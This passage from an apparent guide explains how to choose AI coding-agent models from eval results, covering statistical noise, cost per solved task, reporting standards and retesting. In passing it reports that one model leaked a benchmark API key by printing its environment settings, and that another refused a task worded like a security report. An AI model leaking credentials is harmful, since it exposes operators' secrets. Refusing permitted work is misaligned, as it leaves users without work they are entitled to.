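$$L = s\,\phi(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ again describe the standard normal distribution. Suppose one finalist passed two more of the 50 tasks than the other, a lead of 4 points. In the running example, $m$ is 1.5 points and $s$ is 5.6. Choosing the leader loses 1.6 points on average compared with knowing which model is better, and choosing the runner-up loses 3.1. Taking the runner-up therefore costs only 1.5 points on average, which a lower price can easily outweigh.

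### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

Picking the model with the top score works badly if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose model A passed 40 of 50 tasks (80%) and model B, a late addition, passed 9 of 10 (90%). If the models' true pass rates have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points, shrinking both scores toward that mean gives estimates of 73.7% for A and 72.1% for B.

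Gupta and Miescke (1986), in *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity*, showed that picking the top scorer can be worse than picking at random when the candidates are close in ability and the best one's score is much more precise than the others'. If a model with a true ability of 72% takes 500 tasks, and 39 models with a true ability of 70% take ten each, at least one of the 39 will almost certainly score 80% or more, so the best model will almost never come first. The team should give all finalists the same number of tasks and runs, or compare their shrunken scores.

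Switching from a model already in use also costs money. Suppose a replacement is 2 points better after shrinkage, the team runs 5,000 tasks a year, and each failure costs $12 of an engineer's time. The replacement saves $1,200 a year, but a few days of adapting prompts and permissions would use up that saving. Jarmak advises writing down the smallest improvement that would justify deployment before running the eval, so that the result can't influence the threshold.

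Rare but serious failures can matter more than the pass rate. If a model never deletes data in 50 independent runs, its true deletion rate could still be nearly 6%. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) found that Muse Spark 1.2 began many of its runs by printing its environment settings, which exposed the benchmark's API key in the run records. No other model leaked anything. The leak was not reflected in Muse's pass rate of 76%. The team should list the events that disqualify a candidate in advance, then search every run for them, including the runs that passed.

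### Cost per solved task

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct solution as

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

where $C$ is the average cost of an attempt and $R$ is the success rate. For an eval set, the team can divide the bill for all runs, including failed ones, by the number of passes.

Leaving out failed runs can change the result a lot, because failures are often expensive. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and took about four times as long. GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but made the most calls and took the longest. On the very long tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra. A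 low cost per solved task can also mean that a model solves only easy tasks, so the pass rate should be reported with it.

imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* shows how an exclusion can hide a cost. One or two runs in Pi kept getting stuck until a four-hour limit ended them, and imec left the affected passes out of its figures. It gives $10.16 as the cost of renting a GPU for one pass through the 64 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B in Pi. With a stuck run, the pass lasts at least four hours and costs at least $18. With 28 tasks solved, the cost per solved task rises from 36 to at least 65 cents.

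Dividing by the success rate assumes that a further attempt might succeed and that someone can recognize success. If an engineer takes over each failed task instead, the expected cost per task is

$$C + (1-R)\,H$$

where $H$ is the cost of noticing and repairing a failure. A more expensive configuration $A$ is then worth its price compared with $B$ if

$$H > \frac{C_A-C_B}{R_A-R_B}$$

### Choosing between two configurations

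Kryukov and Petrov ran each model three times on 21 Rails tasks in the same harness. The costs per solved task follow from their totals:

| Model | Runs passed | Cost of all runs | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 of 63 | $75 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 63 | $120 | $2.07 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 of 63 | $3.31 | $0.06 |

Fable is an easy choice over Opus. It passed as many runs, cost less and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, compared with 9.7 for Opus. If someone is waiting for the result, the time can matter more than the bill. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) prices waiting at the US mean hourly wage of $33.54, and at that rate Opus's extra 4.3 minutes cost $2.40 per run.

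The choice between Fable and GLM depends on the cost of a failure. Fable costs $1.14 more per run and its pass rate is 9.5 percentage points higher, so it is worth the price if a failure costs more than about $12, or 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. Most failed code changes probably take longer than that to notice and repair, so Fable would be cheaper overall, although its cost per solved task is 20 times higher.

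That conclusion assumes the 9.5-point gap is real. Kryukov and Petrov advise reading each score as 21 observations with about 5 points of noise either way. If the true gap is 3 points, the break-even cost rises to $38. If the team has tests that reliably catch failures, it can avoid choosing between them by running GLM first and Fable only on GLM's failures, for about 26 cents a task.

Another option is to run a cheap model at a higher effort setting. Kryukov and Petrov found that GPT-5.6 Luna passed 73% of runs at its default setting and about 86% at high effort, where a full pass cost $1.36.

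*Claw-Eval* (2026) divides the cost of three attempts by the share of tasks that a model passed all three times, which is a useful measure for work that nobody checks. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.67 per task by this measure and passed 70.8% of tasks all three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $2.06 and passed 68.3%, while GLM 5 Turbo cost $0.58 but passed 57.1%.

The team should apply data restrictions before comparing models. If a contract forbids sending code to a provider, dropping that provider's models before screening saves money and leaves fewer chances for a model to win by luck. Models run on machines the company owns or rents may still qualify. imec paid $9 to $45 for a pass through its tasks this way, compared with about $98 at Anthropic's token prices.

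A team can also fairly break a tie by choosing the model whose behavior it prefers, provided it reports that this was the reason. AkitaOnRails ranked other models above Claude Opus 4.6, but Akita kept using Opus every day because of its behavior.

### What the report should contain

A colleague should be able to check the choice from the report without asking the team what it left out.

| Report | Reason |
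|---|---|
| Every model, harness, prompt and setting tried | Shows how many chances luck had to produce the top score |
| Source of the tasks, number of tasks and runs, rule for a pass | Shows what the score measures |
| Model identifier, provider, dates, harness version, effort and limits | Lets someone repeat the test |
| Result, tokens, cost and time of every run, by task | Allows paired tests and new cost calculations |
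| Intervals for the scores and for the differences | Shows which gaps luck could explain |
| Exclusions, reruns, timeouts and judge errors | Shows whether all candidates got equal treatment |
| Edits to prompts, tools, tasks or graders, and the failures that prompted them | Shows which scores tuning may have raised |
| Decision rule and confirmation score | Separates the choice from the estimate |

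Published papers show that much of this is practical. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) lists every model it planned to test and the reason for each exclusion. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports each model's identifier, first access date and number of attempts, and keeps the run records in case a provider withdraws a model. It also confirms that the reference solution passes every task and that an agent that does nothing passes none.

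*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) shows how to report a comparison on only 40 tasks. Using the larger of two models raised the success rate by 26.7 points (interval 14.2 to 39.2, Holm-corrected p = 0.003) and added 2.7 cents per task. The paper gives the same kinds of figures for comparisons that found no clear difference.

Reports often omit cost. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found no token or dollar costs even in AgentBench, the agent benchmark with the best overall disclosure. A report should also state how it scores missing results. Next.js counts an eval as a failure if the model has never run it, so a low score in its table may partly reflect missing runs.

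Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a standard disclosure called a Harness Card. It has seven parts:

- Execution covers the sandbox, network access and limits on time and steps.
- Tools covers the tools available and the format of their error messages.
- Context covers how the harness shortens, retrieves and remembers text.
- Scheduling covers retries, delegation and the stopping rule.
- Observability covers the logs and saved states.
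- Verification covers checks on the model's output.
- Governance covers permissions and human approval.

The card describes the harness in much more detail than the table above, which helps to explain why a model did badly in it. But the card has no field for the candidates tried, the prompts discarded or the uncertainty of the scores, so a team could fill in every field and still report a model that won by luck. A team therefore needs both the card and the table. A team using a commercial harness may be unable to fill in every field of the card, which makes the exact version number more important.

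Zhang, Xu and colleagues also recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses and counting how often the models' ranking changes. In their experiment, they reported the score of each run and the cost of each model-harness pair. A single cost per model would have been misleading, because the full harness cut GPT-5.4's cost by a third compared with the minimal one but raised GLM-5.1's by 71%.

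### Correcting a misleading table

Suppose a team announces these results on its 50 tasks:

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Code | 88% | $0.90 |
| C | OpenCode | 86% | $0.50 |
| B | Codex | 84% | $0.60 |

The announcement also says that A is the best model and solves 88% of the team's work, and that C beats B and costs the least. The table omits three facts found in the run records: the team screened 40 models, edited A's prompt after reading its failures, and deleted eight of C's runs that had reached the time limit.

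If A passes 44 tasks and B passes 42, with six tasks passed only by A and four only by B, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.75. That doesn't support calling A the best model. The harnesses also differ, so even a clear lead would reflect the combination of model and harness, not the model alone.

**"A solves 88% of our work."** Under the running example's assumptions, shrinkage lowers this estimate to about 77%. The prompt edits may have inflated the score further, and the only way to measure by how much is to test on unused tasks.

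C scores higher than B only if its timeouts are left out. C passed 36 of the 42 tasks it finished, or 86%, compared with 84% for B. Counting the timeouts as failures gives C 36 of 50, or 72%, which is 12 points behind B.

If each timeout cost $2.50, C was the most expensive per solved task, so the claim that it costs the least would be wrong. Its total bill was $41, or $1.14 per solved task, compared with $1.02 for A and $0.71 for B.

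A corrected announcement could read: "We screened 40 models. We couldn't tell from the tests whether A or B is better, so we chose B because it costs less per solved task. B then passed 19 of 25 previously unused tasks, or 76%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 89%."

Readers can make some of these mistakes with real tables too. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% (56 of 122 tasks), followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each (53 tasks). The three models also ran in different harnesses, as the table shows.

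Evaluators may also be tempted to exclude a task after seeing the results. Claude Fable 5 refused a task worded like a security report, and Kryukov and Petrov counted the refusals as failures, ranking it at 90%. They noted that it might have led with about 95% if it hadn't refused. The 90% figure is the right one for anyone who might give the model such work.

### When to test again

| Event | What to do |
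|---|---|
| A promising new model appears | Run it and the current model on the same tasks in the same week |
| The harness or provider changes | Rerun the chosen configuration and compare tokens, time and cost as well as passes |
| Only the price changes | Recalculate the cost from saved token counts |
| The team finds a grading error | Regrade the saved outputs of every model |
| The kind of work changes | Reweight the task families or add new tasks |
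| Failures in real use exceed the confirmation estimate | Read the failures, then check for changes in the model, provider or work |

A harness update can raise the bill without an obvious change in quality. When imec installed version 2.1.233 of Claude Code, the share of prompt text that the server could reuse from earlier requests fell from about 97% to 30%, and replies slowed down. Staying on one harness version and testing each upgrade before installing it guards against such problems. If a provider offers no fixed model version, Jarmak advises recording the test dates and treating later differences in results as a possible sign that the model has changed.

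Regrading can also change the choice. When AkitaOnRails checked 24 models' programs against the source code of the library the programs used, several programs thought to call nonexistent functions turned out to be correct. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved up to the top tier.

A rerun of 50 tasks detects only large drops in quality. With the run-to-run noise assumed earlier, even an 11-point drop could be chance. Tokens, time and cost per run often reveal a change sooner. If the team reopens the choice, it needs new confirmation tasks, because it has already seen how the current configuration did on the old ones.
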